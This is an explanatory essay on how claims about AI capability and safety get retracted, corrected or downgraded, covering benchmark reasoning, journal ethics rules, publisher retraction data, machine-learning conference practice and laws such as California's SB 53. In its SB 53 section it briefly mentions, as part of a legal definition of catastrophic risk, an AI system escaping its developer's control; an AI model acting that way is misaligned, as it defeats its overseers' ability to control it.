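# Retracting or downgrading published claims about AI capability and safety

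## What is the difference between retracting a claim and downgrading it?

A retraction is a formal public statement that readers can no longer rely on a publication or one of its claims. A downgrade publicly reduces the size, scope or certainty of a claim, but readers can still rely on the weaker version. Publishers retract or downgrade when someone finds a fault in the evidence.

A claim is one statement that its authors ask readers to believe, and a single paper or announcement usually contains several. A capability claim is about what an AI system can do, or how well it does it. A safety claim is that a system lacks a dangerous ability or tendency, or that a safeguard on it works. Most of the vocabulary for retracting or downgrading such claims comes from scholarly journals, but the claims themselves come from a chain of reasoning specific to AI testing, which needs explaining first.

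### From a test result to a headline

Many claims about AI systems start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides the classic kind into four parts: the problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and test portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. A model takes the test through a harness, the software and tools that give it the tasks, let it take actions such as executing code, and collect its answers. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or answers, so a high score may reflect memory. Developers report their own tests of a model's abilities and safety in a document called a system card.

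Suppose a company called Alder (an invented one) announces that its model "Heron 2 fixes software faults as well as a professional engineer, and we recommend it for unsupervised maintenance." Four steps lie underneath the first half of that sentence:

1. The observed result: Alder gave Heron 2 a benchmark of 500 faulty programs, and 410 of its repairs passed the benchmark's automatic checks.
2. The score: 410 out of 500 is 82%.
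3. The inference about ability: Heron 2 can repair roughly four in five faults of this sort, including faults in programs it has never met.
4. The headline: five engineers averaged 80% on the same tasks, so Heron 2 is as good as a professional.

Now suppose that the five engineers had ten minutes per task and could not run the programs. That removes support only for the headline. The 410 passes still happened, the arithmetic is still right, and the inference about unfamiliar programs is as strong as before.

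Or suppose that 150 of the 500 tasks, solutions included, were in Heron 2's training data. The result and the score are still accurate records of the test, but they no longer support the headline claim about unfamiliar programs. But if Alder can identify those 150 tasks, it may find that the model passed 144 of them and 266 of the other 350. The 76% pass rate on the clean tasks would support a somewhat smaller claim.

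A faulty checker does more damage. If the automatic checks accepted repairs that do not work, the 82% does not measure working repairs, and every claim based on it fails. Alder still has the repairs on file and can grade them again. This is an example of rescoring, which means recomputing published results after someone has repaired the tasks, the grader or the statistical model. The announcement is left with no support only if the logs turn out to come from a different model.

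Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of this reasoning as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where *M(F)* is the measurements on a set of models *F*, *A* is a set of assumptions, and *I* is the inference that someone wants to draw. For the most modest inference, from a score to performance on fresh examples of the same problem, they give three assumptions that suffice: the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Contamination violates the independence of data and model. More ambitious inferences (to other benchmarks, to the task in general, to a practical decision) each need further assumptions. They borrow a picture from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, in which the steps are spans of a bridge, and one failing span can bring down the inference while the others remain sound.

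A retraction withdraws support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Under the formula, *I* may still be true even if *A* fails. Heron 2 may well be as good as an engineer, but Alder hasn't given anyone a reason to think so.

Real announcements often don't state the third step. That step requires construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it sets out to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same as general capabilities. When authors leave the step out, a reader who later learns of a fault has to reconstruct the step before working out what the fault affects.

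### The remedies

| Remedy | What it is | What a reader should do with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | A public, formal statement that a publication or claim is no longer reliable; the original normally stays visible, with a mark on it | Ignore it as evidence |
| Removal | Taking the text itself offline | Ignore it as evidence |
| Expression of concern | A published warning that a work is under serious doubt which nobody has yet settled | Suspend judgement |
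| Correction | A published notice that repairs an error while the main findings stand | Believe the main findings, with the repaired details |
| Downgrade | A public reduction in a claim's size, scope or certainty | Believe a smaller version |

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, describes retraction in its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) as a way to alert readers to work so flawed that they cannot rely on its findings. An honest error can be reason enough to retract a paper. COPE says the purpose is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors", though some formal grounds for retraction concern conduct.

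Retracted texts rarely disappear, though people often assume they do. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a standard for how publishers should label such items, treats removal as a separate and rare step for cases such as a court order, a threat to someone's privacy or a risk to public health. Even then, the publisher keeps the bibliographic record. The *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) likewise call for retracted articles to stay public under a clear label.

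An editor issues an expression of concern when they have a credible worry about an article but too little information to act on it. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* lists the three outcomes COPE expects: no change to the article, a correction or retraction, or no resolution. If the concern is never resolved, the notice can stay in place permanently, with readers still expected to suspend judgement.

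Guidance differs on how large an error a correction can fix. *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, Science Editor's unofficial digest of COPE's guidance, reserves corrections for small errors that don't affect the conclusions. ICMJE is more permissive and calls for a correction even when a coding mistake has put wrong numbers throughout an article, provided the direction and implications of the results don't change. If an honest mistake changes the results in a major way but the underlying science looks valid, ICMJE allows retraction with republication, in which the journal withdraws the original and, after further review, publishes a corrected version in its place.

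Unlike a correction, a downgrade need not involve a wrong number. Every figure in Alder's announcement could be right while the headline claims more than they support. Journals have no standard notice called a downgrade, so authors downgrade a claim through a correction, a new version or a follow-up paper, and companies do it by amending a post or system card. Readers must be able to see the change for it to count as a downgrade. If Alder rewrites the claim on its web page without saying so, that is a silent edit, and people who read the first version go on believing it.

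### What exactly gets withdrawn

"They retracted it" can mean that they withdrew a whole paper, one claim in it, a score, a benchmark or a recommendation.

Journals retract whole papers. They used to issue partial retractions too, but NISO reports that COPE now discourages them because readers could not easily tell "which parts may be relied upon". That concern is fair, and it applies to any notice that withdraws only some claims. But when one claim out of eight fails, it leaves an editor with an awkward choice between correcting the paper and retracting all of it. A company that publishes its own system card can withdraw the sentence about engineers and keep the 82% figure, as long as it says which claims still stand.

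A leaderboard's maintainers can strike out a single score without changing the paper that reported it. Deprecating a benchmark means declaring that people should no longer use some or all of it. This does not by itself retract the scores that models have already earned on it. A benchmark can also stop being useful even when its scores are correct. On MNIST, a classic test of reading handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, and researchers regard it as essentially solved. Those scores are still valid, but they are no longer much help in judging which new method is better.

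Withdrawing a recommendation also does not require changing the score it relies on. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that interpreting a score correctly does not by itself justify using it to make a decision, and that rejecting this use does not necessarily undermine the interpretation. Suppose Heron 2's failed repairs tend to delete customer data. Alder should then immediately withdraw its recommendation of unsupervised maintenance, but it can leave the 82% score unchanged.

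### Unsupported, overstated, out of date

Three conditions tend to get lumped together as "that claim turned out to be wrong", and they need different treatment.

An unsupported claim never had adequate evidence. If the Heron 2 logs came from another model, the claim was already unsupported when Alder published it, even if nobody knew. The same evidence can't support a weaker claim either, which is a reason to retract the claim rather than downgrade it.

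An overstated claim has real evidence behind it, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the example of ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs. Many researchers treated falling error rates on ImageNet as a measure of progress in image classification generally. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test with new images, collected in the same way as the old ones, and found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, though the ranking of the models held. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is weak support for claims about error rates elsewhere and much better support for claims about which models are better. This downgrades the scope of the original claim but leaves much of it intact.

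Claims about what AI *cannot* do get overstated in the same way. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, teams submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using survey data on 4,242 families. All did poorly. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A larger sample or better questions might have changed the result, so it doesn't establish that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka keep a narrower claim, that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, particularly for young and marginalised groups.

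An out-of-date claim was true of an older model and properly supported, so publishing it was not a mistake. ICMJE asks for corrections of factual errors that authors should have recognised at the time of publication, and adds that "evolving science and methods are not errors". An out-of-date claim needs a date, the name of the model it described and a pointer to newer results.

The hard cases are mixtures. Say that in 2024 Alder tested Heron 1 and wrote that "language models cannot repair programs of more than a thousand lines". By 2026 Heron 2 does so routinely, and people call the old sentence outdated. It is, but it was also overstated from the start, because a test of one model could not support a statement about all of them. The sentence "Heron 1 could not do this in our tests" would still be true today. To sort the conditions, one has to ask what the evidence supported on the day of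 publication, about the system that the authors actually tested. Later models have no bearing on that. (Sorting particular faults, such as contamination or a broken grader, takes a more detailed test.)

### What goes wrong when the remedy doesn't fit

Downgrading a claim that should be retracted leaves a false claim in use. If Alder responds to the discovery about its logs by adding "approximately" to the 82%, customers will keep handing over their software because of a test that never happened. Journals have made the same kind of mistake. When COPE issued its first retraction guidelines, its chair, Liz Wager, told Times Higher Education's *Research intelligence* that some journals faced "really clear evidence of misconduct" and did not retract.

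She also described the opposite error, in which editors were "too gung-ho" and authors demanded retraction where it was clearly inappropriate. Retracting too readily can discard useful evidence. If researchers had responded to the rebuilt ImageNet test by throwing out every result on the original, they would have lost a ranking of models that later datasets confirmed. COPE's 2019 guidelines advised against retraction when the main findings are still reliable and a correction could address the problem.

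Severity also discourages candour, because authors are often the first to learn that something is wrong with their own work and are less likely to say so if the only remedy looks like disgrace. The evidence for this is mostly testimony from people close to the process. One contributor to COPE's forum discussion *Expressions of Concern* wrote that even an expression of concern, which is a provisional notice, is perceived as a "mini-retraction", and that editors hold off from posting one. In machine learning the reluctance seems to go further. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field's conferences should set up a track for refutations and critiques, calls voluntary withdrawal of an accepted paper "culturally abnormal", even when its authors acknowledge the mistake.

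## Who can require a claim to be withdrawn, and on what grounds?

Authors can usually withdraw their own claims. Whether anyone else can make them do so depends mostly on where they published. A journal editor can retract a paper over its authors' objections. The organisers of the big machine-learning conferences seem to have no such power, and a company's announcement on its own website has no outside editor. Only the law can constrain those announcements, and so far it has required evidence and disclosure from companies more often than retraction.

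### The rules for journals

COPE's guidelines are the closest thing journals have to a common set of rules, but COPE can't retract anything itself. Its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, says in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that it "is not a regulator". It influences journals through membership. Members had found its earlier "Core Practices" too vague, and in 2026 it brought back a Code of Conduct that sets mandatory standards for them. A COPE subcommittee handles complaints under the code. COPE may discipline a journal that ignores the code, but the journal's papers stay as they are until an editor acts.

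Under version 3 of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) retraction guidelines, from September 2025, the editor makes the final decision on a retraction unless they are compromised or have a conflict of interest. This is partly to keep commercial interests out of the decision. Publishers can help to investigate, recommend a course of action and sign the notice. According to COPE's 2019 guidelines, authors, institutions and readers can all ask for a retraction, and an editor can retract a paper even if none of the authors agree.

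COPE wrote the 2019 guidelines mainly for journal articles, but says in a footnote that they may also apply to preprints and "other published documents". If so, the criteria could cover a system card, but nobody outside the company that published it has an editor's power over it.

Editors should consider retracting a publication when they have clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, whether because of a major error, such as a miscalculation, or because data were invented or doctored. The 2019 list also includes problems with how the work was done or published: plagiarism, publishing the same findings twice without saying so, using data without permission, infringing copyright, unethical research, manipulated peer review and hiding a major conflict of interest.

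A retraction on conduct grounds doesn't mean the findings are wrong. If Alder's researchers had copied half of a Heron 2 paper from a rival, a journal could retract it for plagiarism, but that wouldn't change the result of 410 passes. Readers need to know why a paper was retracted before they decide which of its claims to stop believing.

The 2025 revision mostly expanded the grounds that concern conduct. Retraction Watch reports that COPE now recommends retraction for any form of misrepresentation, such as identity theft, fictitious authors, undisclosed involvement of AI, and paper mills (businesses that produce and sell fake manuscripts). It also recommends retraction when editors can't verify who wrote a paper. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said that paper mills and similar abuses of peer review were the biggest reason for the update.

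One ground for withdrawal can apply even when the authors did nothing wrong. The 2025 criteria, as summarized by Science Editor, cover any meta-analysis or systematic review whose conclusions rely on content that a journal has since corrected or retracted. A survey that pools scores from thirty benchmark papers could lose its main conclusion this way.

In 2019, the standard for retraction was clear evidence. The 2025 key points add a looser standard, under which editors may retract if they no longer have confidence in the reported results and conclusions. CONCYTEC's *Correcciones post-publicación y retracciones* (training slides from Peru's national science council) translates these key points into Spanish.

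This matters when nobody can prove an error. Suppose a journal had published the Heron 2 results and Alder could no longer produce the logs. There would be no clear evidence that the 82% is wrong, but an editor might reasonably lose confidence in it. Science Editor's digest lists data that existed at publication but are no longer available under expressions of concern, a milder remedy than retraction.

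The main differences between the two versions are these:

| Question | 2019 guidelines | 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| How strong must the case be? | Clear evidence that the findings are unreliable | Clear evidence can justify retraction; editors may also retract if they no longer have confidence in the results |
| Should the editor wait for an institution to investigate? | Waiting may be appropriate if there is an allegation of misconduct | Not if the editor is confident that the article is unreliable |
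| Who decides? | Always the editor | The editor, unless compromised or conflicted |
| What about manipulated peer review? | A ground for retraction, in general terms | Names fake reviewers, paper mills and citation manipulation, and adds rules for retracting papers in batches |
| What about AI? | Not mentioned | Undisclosed involvement of AI counts as misrepresentation |

Chescheir told Retraction Watch that editors who retract papers in batches sometimes include honest authors' papers along with the fraudulent ones. COPE now recommends that editors offer these authors a new review before publishing the retraction notices.

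### When a correction is enough

COPE's 2019 guidelines favour a correction if the main findings are still reliable, while Science Editor's digest of the 2025 guidelines allows one only for small errors unconnected with misconduct. The two tests can give different results when an error is large but doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose a fault in Alder's script made every figure in the paper several points too high, but Heron 2 still repairs most of the programs. The 2019 wording clearly favours a correction, but an error that affects every figure is hard to call "small", as the digest requires. The 2019 test seems better because it depends on what readers can still believe. The digest is also unofficial, so the word "small" shouldn't be given much weight.

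Either way, someone has to decide what the main finding is. If Alder's paper were titled "Heron 2 matches professional engineers", the ten-minute limit on the human engineers would invalidate its main finding. If the title described only a new test of program repair, the same flaw would affect a secondary claim, and a correction would be enough. Authors who claim less therefore get a milder remedy for the same mistake, which is fair because they asked readers to believe less.

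ICMJE, the medical editors' committee, also notes in *Scientific Misconduct* that inappropriate methodology can compromise research badly enough to lead to retraction. This matters for AI testing because a careful, honest team can choose a bad test, and much of the trouble with benchmarks is of this kind. When one of an author's papers turns out to be fraudulent, editors may ask the author's institution to vouch for the earlier work, or they may retract it or announce that its validity is uncertain.

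### Expressions of concern, and how long editors can wait

Science Editor lists four situations that call for an expression of concern:

- The concerns are serious and credible, but the evidence of misconduct is inconclusive.
- There is evidence of misconduct, but the authors' institution has declined to investigate or hasn't finished.
- The editor has asked the authors for more information and they can't supply it immediately.
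- Someone has breached the journal's policy in a way that nobody can now put right, as with the missing data.

According to Retraction Watch, COPE's advice is to publish one if settling a credible concern will take some time, such as several months.

Under COPE's current guidance, as The Scholarly Kitchen quotes it, editors should notify the institution early if they suspect misconduct, but should not wait for its verdict once they are confident that the article is unreliable. This largely removes what used to be a respectable reason for delay, that a university was still investigating. Ridgway describes a division of labour in which editors judge whether the paper is credible and institutions judge whether the authors are to blame. This suits research from AI companies, where there may be no university to hold an inquiry.

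Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland academic whose work has led to many retractions, welcomed the change but told Retraction Watch that the advice on timing is still too vague. He wants journals to publish the notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract, which can now take many months. Chescheir answered that COPE set no deadline because cases vary so much in length. That explains why investigations have no deadline, but it answers Grey less well, because he was asking about the delay after the decision.

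COPE acknowledged in 2019 that fear of lawsuits also slows editors down. It thought authors would usually have no grounds to sue over a retraction if the journal had investigated properly, and cited the researcher Mario Saad's case against the American Diabetes Association. It still suggested getting legal advice on the wording of notices, and recommended sticking to proven facts.

### What publishers do in practice

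Publishers apply these rules very unevenly. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, downloaded the Retraction Watch database in February 2026 and selected the nine publishers with the most entries. To these he added the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computing conferences. This gave him 46,087 retractions from 1997 to early 2026. He compared the publishers' rates of retraction, their delays and the reasons on record. Four of the ten show how wide the range is:

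| Publisher | Retractions | Retractions per 10,000 publications | Median delay | Most common recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.02 | 480 days | Problems with results or conclusions (92%) |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.70 | 41 days | Misconduct (44%) |
| ACM | 354 | 5.65 | 189 days | Compromised peer review (98%) |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 3.97 | 558 days | Involvement of a third party (22%) |

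Hindawi's retraction rate is about 80 times Elsevier's. Much of the difference comes from mass retractions of suspected paper-mill output after another publisher, Wiley, bought Hindawi. A high rate may mean that a publisher printed more bad papers or looked harder for them, and Oppenlaender cautions that counts alone can't separate the two explanations.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) matter most here because they specialise in computing and engineering and publish many conference papers. The study covers all their subjects and doesn't report AI papers separately. IEEE announced in 2019 that it would proactively look for problem papers, and its retractions then surged. Over 99% of IEEE's retractions came within a year of publication. Oppenlaender takes this as proof that a publisher can retract quickly and on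 a large scale.

IEEE can retract a paper, but it usually explains very little. The database tags 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions as having limited or no information in the notice. Anyone who relied on one of those papers knows to stop, but often can't tell whether the result was wrong or the authors broke some other rule. The median delay of 41 days between publication and retraction suggests that IEEE catches most of these papers soon after they appear, but it is little guide to what happens when somebody fails to reproduce a result three years later.

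Of ACM's 354 retractions, 347 date from a single quarter of 2021, when it retracted two sets of conference proceedings over compromised peer review. Its digital library opened in 1997, but its first retraction in the database dates from 2020. Plagiarism and misconduct, both common reasons for retraction elsewhere, don't appear among ACM's reasons.

Oppenlaender considers three explanations: ACM's authors may misbehave less, ACM may be worse at detecting problems, or its standard for retraction may be too demanding. He favours the last. ACM calls its own threshold "extremely high", and its COPE membership covers only 48 journals out of everything it publishes. He argues that ACM's authors are unlikely to misbehave less, because ACM and the others draw on overlapping groups of authors who face the same pressure to publish. That's plausible, but he concedes that the data can't settle it.

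His comparison with IEEE is weaker on the reasons for retraction. He describes IEEE's reasons as among the most diverse of the ten publishers, but by his own measure they are the second most concentrated, after ACM's. So many of IEEE's notices are unexplained that its list of reasons is a poor standard for judging ACM. His contrast between the two publishers in the volume and speed of retractions doesn't depend on those reasons.

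When ACM removes a work altogether, it moves it to a "dark archive" that the public can't see, so nobody outside ACM can check how many works are there or why. Some of the retractions that seem to be missing from ACM's record could be removals. If so, researchers who cited those works may never have found out. Oppenlaender recommends that ACM publish at least the titles of removed works and the dates and reasons for their removal.

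Publishers also retract some papers by mistake. The database records 98 reinstatements, in which a publisher restored a paper it had retracted, and 86 of them were at Elsevier. The database can't show how often publishers choose a correction over a retraction, because it excludes minor corrections. The 790 corrections it lists are surely a small fraction of the real number.

### arXiv and the ACL Anthology

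Many AI papers appear first on arXiv, a public repository whose moderators screen submissions but don't referee them. An author can replace a paper with a new version at any time. An erratum goes into a replacement, not a separate submission. To withdraw a paper, the author posts a new version that contains only a notice and a reason. Earlier versions stay public in both cases, because authors can't delete a paper once arXiv has announced it.

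arXiv's administrators can also withdraw a paper that breaks the site's rules, for instance through plagiarism. But a wrong result is not in itself a breach. If Alder had posted its Heron 2 paper there and refused to amend it, critics could post a rebuttal and not much else.

The ACL Anthology, which archives the main conferences in computational linguistics, has remedies closer to a journal's. Authors can attach an erratum, a separate document listing the mistakes, or supply a revision, which becomes the current version while the original remains available. The Anthology can also mark a paper as retracted if its errors are serious enough to undermine its findings, and it reserves removal for rarer cases that raise serious legal or ethical problems. A field that publishes mainly through conferences can therefore have a full set of remedies if somebody maintains the archive and its labels.

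### The machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine-learning conferences, have more prestige in the field than nearly any journal. In *Position*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these conferences have almost no way to fix a bad paper after accepting it. The conferences have no editorial board with the authority to remove a paper, and no procedure for authors or trusted outsiders to attach an erratum. Nothing can compel authors to withdraw a paper. ICLR allows public comments on papers, but few people see them and no independent expert checks them.

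NeurIPS's 2025 guides for reviewers and for the area chairs who oversee them give no power to require that a claim be withdrawn. This is reasonable evidence about NeurIPS's normal practice, but it doesn't prove that an organising committee would be unable to act against outright fraud.

Schaeffer and colleagues blame the structure and transience of conferences, whose organisers change, whereas a journal has a permanent editor. Oppenlaender's figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation, since 9,931 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions were of conference papers or abstracts. The organisers of those conferences also change, but IEEE remains and has a policy and staff to apply it. Machine-learning conferences lack an equivalent body that takes responsibility for old papers.

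The proposal in *Position* is more modest than giving anyone the power to retract. Each conference would add a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge earlier research, including the critics' own. It would work roughly like this:

1. A researcher submits a critique with evidence, such as failed reproductions, a reanalysis or a flaw in a proof.
2. Reviewers judge whether it is correct, whether it addresses the substance of the original, how much it changes the field's understanding, and whether it is constructive. They reject quibbles over details or over who deserves credit.
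3. The authors of the original get a chance to respond and may play a special part in the review.
4. If the conference accepts the critique, it links it directly to the original paper, much as a journal links an erratum.

The name is deliberate, because a track for "reproducibility" would miss papers whose results reproduce but whose interpretation is misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of research on "model collapse", which predicted that AI systems would degrade quickly as they trained on the output of earlier ones. That prediction assumed that each new model would train *only* on the previous model's output. Later studies that used a more realistic mixture of real and synthetic data found little or no decline. The original claim was overstated in the sense of the previous section, and a critique that narrows its scope is in effect a downgrade by someone other than the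 authors.

The track would be less useful for an unsupported claim. If the Heron 2 logs turned out to belong to another model, readers could learn this from a linked critique, but the conference would still present the original as an accepted paper. Readers would have to decide which of two contradictory peer-reviewed papers to believe.

*Position* also answers several objections, including that the main tracks already accept good refutations and that a critical re-examination of deep reinforcement learning even won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques have a harder time in ordinary review because reviewers may not care about the paper they criticize or may have ties to it. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly anecdotal, because hardly anyone has studied the question.

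Critics might also fear that the track would attract nit-picking, feuds and organised campaigns against well-known researchers. The proposed safeguards are the review criteria and the right of reply. These should keep out most trivial submissions, but a determined rival could still get a rigorous paper accepted.

Refutations can also be wrong, so Schaeffer and colleagues suggest stricter review standards and perhaps several rounds of exchange between authors and reviewers. They mention one case in which researchers announced that a method for defending image classifiers wasn't robust, then found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims.

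This is in tension with the rest of their argument. They say reforming peer review is impractical because NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, qualified reviewers are scarce, and a few weeks is too short to find a deep flaw. The same conferences would have to find reviewers for the critiques. Their best reply is that the critic, unlike a reviewer, can spend months on the original paper and give reviewers a specific error to check. That is easier than searching for an unknown one, so the objection doesn't defeat the proposal, but it is a good reason to start with the pilot they suggest.

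NeurIPS set a precedent for adding a track in 2021, when it created one for datasets and benchmarks after deciding that its ordinary criteria discouraged such work. Other outlets already do part of what is proposed. ICLR 2018 began a reproducibility challenge that grew into a separate event, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites reproducibility studies and certifies them. It isn't clear that NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR has since adopted anything like the full proposal.

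### Company announcements and the law

When a company publishes a claim on its own site or in a system card, it is the author, editor and publisher. The laws that might apply to a bad claim have quite different effects on it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has come closest to forcing a withdrawal. Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was good only at classifying academic writing, and that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. Workado settled, and the FTC made the settlement order final in August 2025.

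Under the order, Workado can make claims about how well such products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. In practice, Workado has to withdraw the 98% claim, but it could still advertise a narrower one, such as high accuracy on academic abstracts, if it could show that was true.

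This order compels withdrawal and permits a downgrade. It doesn't require a public notice like the one a journal would attach to a retracted paper, so people who saw the advertisement but never bought the tool may not hear that the claim was withdrawn or downgraded. The order binds only Workado. The general ban on deceptive practices covers other companies, but the FTC has to pursue them case by case. Alder's line about matching a professional engineer would be a natural target if Alder used it to sell Heron 2, while a technical paper that nobody uses for marketing would be a much less obvious one.

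The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, relies on developers to correct their own claims. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk". A developer that signs the chapter agrees to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which describes a model's risks and explains why the developer considers them acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, it must update the report and include a changelog that explains what changed and why. For its most capable models, the developer also agrees to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

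If Alder had told the AI Office that Heron 2 couldn't carry out serious cyberattacks, based on a test whose grader later proved faulty, it would have to revisit its reasoning and correct the report even if the model hadn't changed. Machine-learning conferences impose no duty this strong on authors. But the report goes to a regulator. Signatories publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive material. The public could therefore go on reading the old announcement after the AI Office had received a corrected report.

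Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which the code helps developers comply with, is binding. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer for supplying misleading information in response to a formal request. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, which is much more drastic than retracting a claim and could still leave the original claim uncorrected.

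California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of "frontier" models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

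The law is narrow. Catastrophic risk means roughly an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as biological weapons or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Alder's boast about engineers falls well outside that definition. SB 53 also exempts statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

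SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and it punishes deception. It does not expressly require them to withdraw or correct a statement that was reasonable when they made it. A company might honestly report that its model failed a bioweapons test, then discover a year later that the test was broken. Leaving the old report online would not clearly violate the statute, but repeating the claim would be much riskier because the company could no longer plead good faith.

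## Which faults defeat a claim and which only weaken it?

Journals retract a paper when readers can no longer rely on its findings, but their rules give little help in deciding when that is the case. A fault defeats a claim if removing the faulty part leaves too little evidence to support the claim, and only weakens it if the remaining evidence supports a more limited version. Telling the two apart usually requires redoing the calculation.

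### A test in six steps

1. Write down the exact claim: which system, on which tasks, by which measure, and compared with what. If a publication makes several claims, test each one separately.
2. Check that the evidence exists and that the authors obtained it honestly. If not, withdraw the claim and stop.
3. Remove the faulty part, or repair it if the raw material still exists.
4. Recompute the result from what is left.
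5. Compare the new result with the claim in direction (is A still better than B?), size (by how much?) and scope (on which tasks, for which systems?). If the evidence no longer supports the direction, withdraw the claim. If only the size or scope has shrunk, downgrade it. If nothing important has changed, publish a correction.
6. If nobody can recompute the result, decide whether to suspend the claim or withdraw it.

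This test combines several sources and is not an official procedure. Step 2 follows from COPE's guidelines, which make invented data a ground for retraction. Step 5 extends the rule in ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* that a correction is enough if the direction and implications of the results still hold. Size and scope are separate checks here because many AI claims are about how much better a system is or how widely its ability extends. Step 6 draws on COPE's advice about expressions of concern. The other steps come from ordinary statistical practice, but ICMJE's rule depends on them, since an editor can't know whether an error changed the direction of a result until someone has recomputed it.

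People tend to rush step 1. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026), a philosophical paper about AI-written scholarship, offers a useful checklist for it. What Jing calls an "evaluation contract" covers the materials, tasks and criteria of a test, the inferences it permits, and the conditions under which it would count as failed. Writing these down makes it much easier to see which of them a fault affects.

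The choice in step 6 depends on whether the fault is proven or only suspected. If someone has shown that Alder's grader was broken, and Alder has deleted Heron 2's answers and shut the model down, nobody can repair the result, so Alder should withdraw any claim that needs it. If the broken grader is only a rumour, Alder should suspend the claim while somebody investigates. Authors shouldn't be able to delay a retraction by ignoring questions, and Retraction Watch reports that COPE now lists uncooperative authors among the things that should not delay one.

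ICMJE accepts that an editor may reasonably decide not to correct a paper more than ten years old, partly because the authors or data may be hard to find. AI results can become hard to check much sooner, because a company may retire a model within a couple of years and leave nobody able to run it.

### A worked example

Two hypothetical models, A and B, are tested on the same benchmark of 1,000 tasks. A solves 620 and B solves 550, and their developers' paper makes three claims: A beats B, the scores are 62% and 55%, and both models solve more than half the tasks. Then someone finds a bug in the grader that affects 100 of the tasks.

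| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tasks, as published | 620 (62.0%) | 550 (55.0%) | 7.0 points |
| Credited on the 100 affected tasks | 90 | 30 | Not meaningful |
| The other 900 tasks | 530 (58.9%) | 520 (57.8%) | 1.1 points |

The evidence is real and nobody was dishonest, so the test continues to step 3. The simplest repair is to drop the 100 tasks. A is still ahead on the other 900, but by only ten tasks, and a lead that small could easily be luck. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the developers drew a fresh set of similar tasks. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, it is

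$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two success rates and $n$ is the number of tasks. With rates of 58.9% and 57.8% on 900 tasks, this comes to about 2.3 points. The gap of 1.1 points is about half a standard error. Researchers usually want about two before they call a difference real, and the published gap was more than three.

A's score falls from 62.0% to 58.9% and B's rises from 55.0% to 57.8%, and both scores now cover 900 tasks. A still scores higher, but the gap is only half a standard error, so the developers have to withdraw "A beats B". They can't replace it with "A and B are equally good" either, because a gap that small is also compatible with a real lead of several points for either model.

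The claim that both models solve more than half the tasks stands even without the repair. If both had failed all 100 affected tasks, A would still have solved 530 of the 1,000 and B 520. This kind of worst-case calculation is worth trying before suspending any claim, since it may show that the claim holds whatever the missing results turn out to be. Here it doesn't establish which model is ahead, because A's true total could be anywhere from 530 to 630 and B's from 520 to 620.

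The independence assumption is crude, because both models took the same tasks. A better analysis would use only the tasks where one model succeeded and the other failed. If there were just 20 of these, with A winning 15 and B winning 5, the probability of a split at least that uneven between equally good models would be about 4% by an exact test. A much smaller lead might then be enough to support "A beats B". But two models that each fail about 40% of the tasks would have to be extremely alike to disagree on only 20 out of 900. If they disagreed on 200, with A winning 105, the lead would again look like chance. The developers should publish the results for each task so that readers can check.

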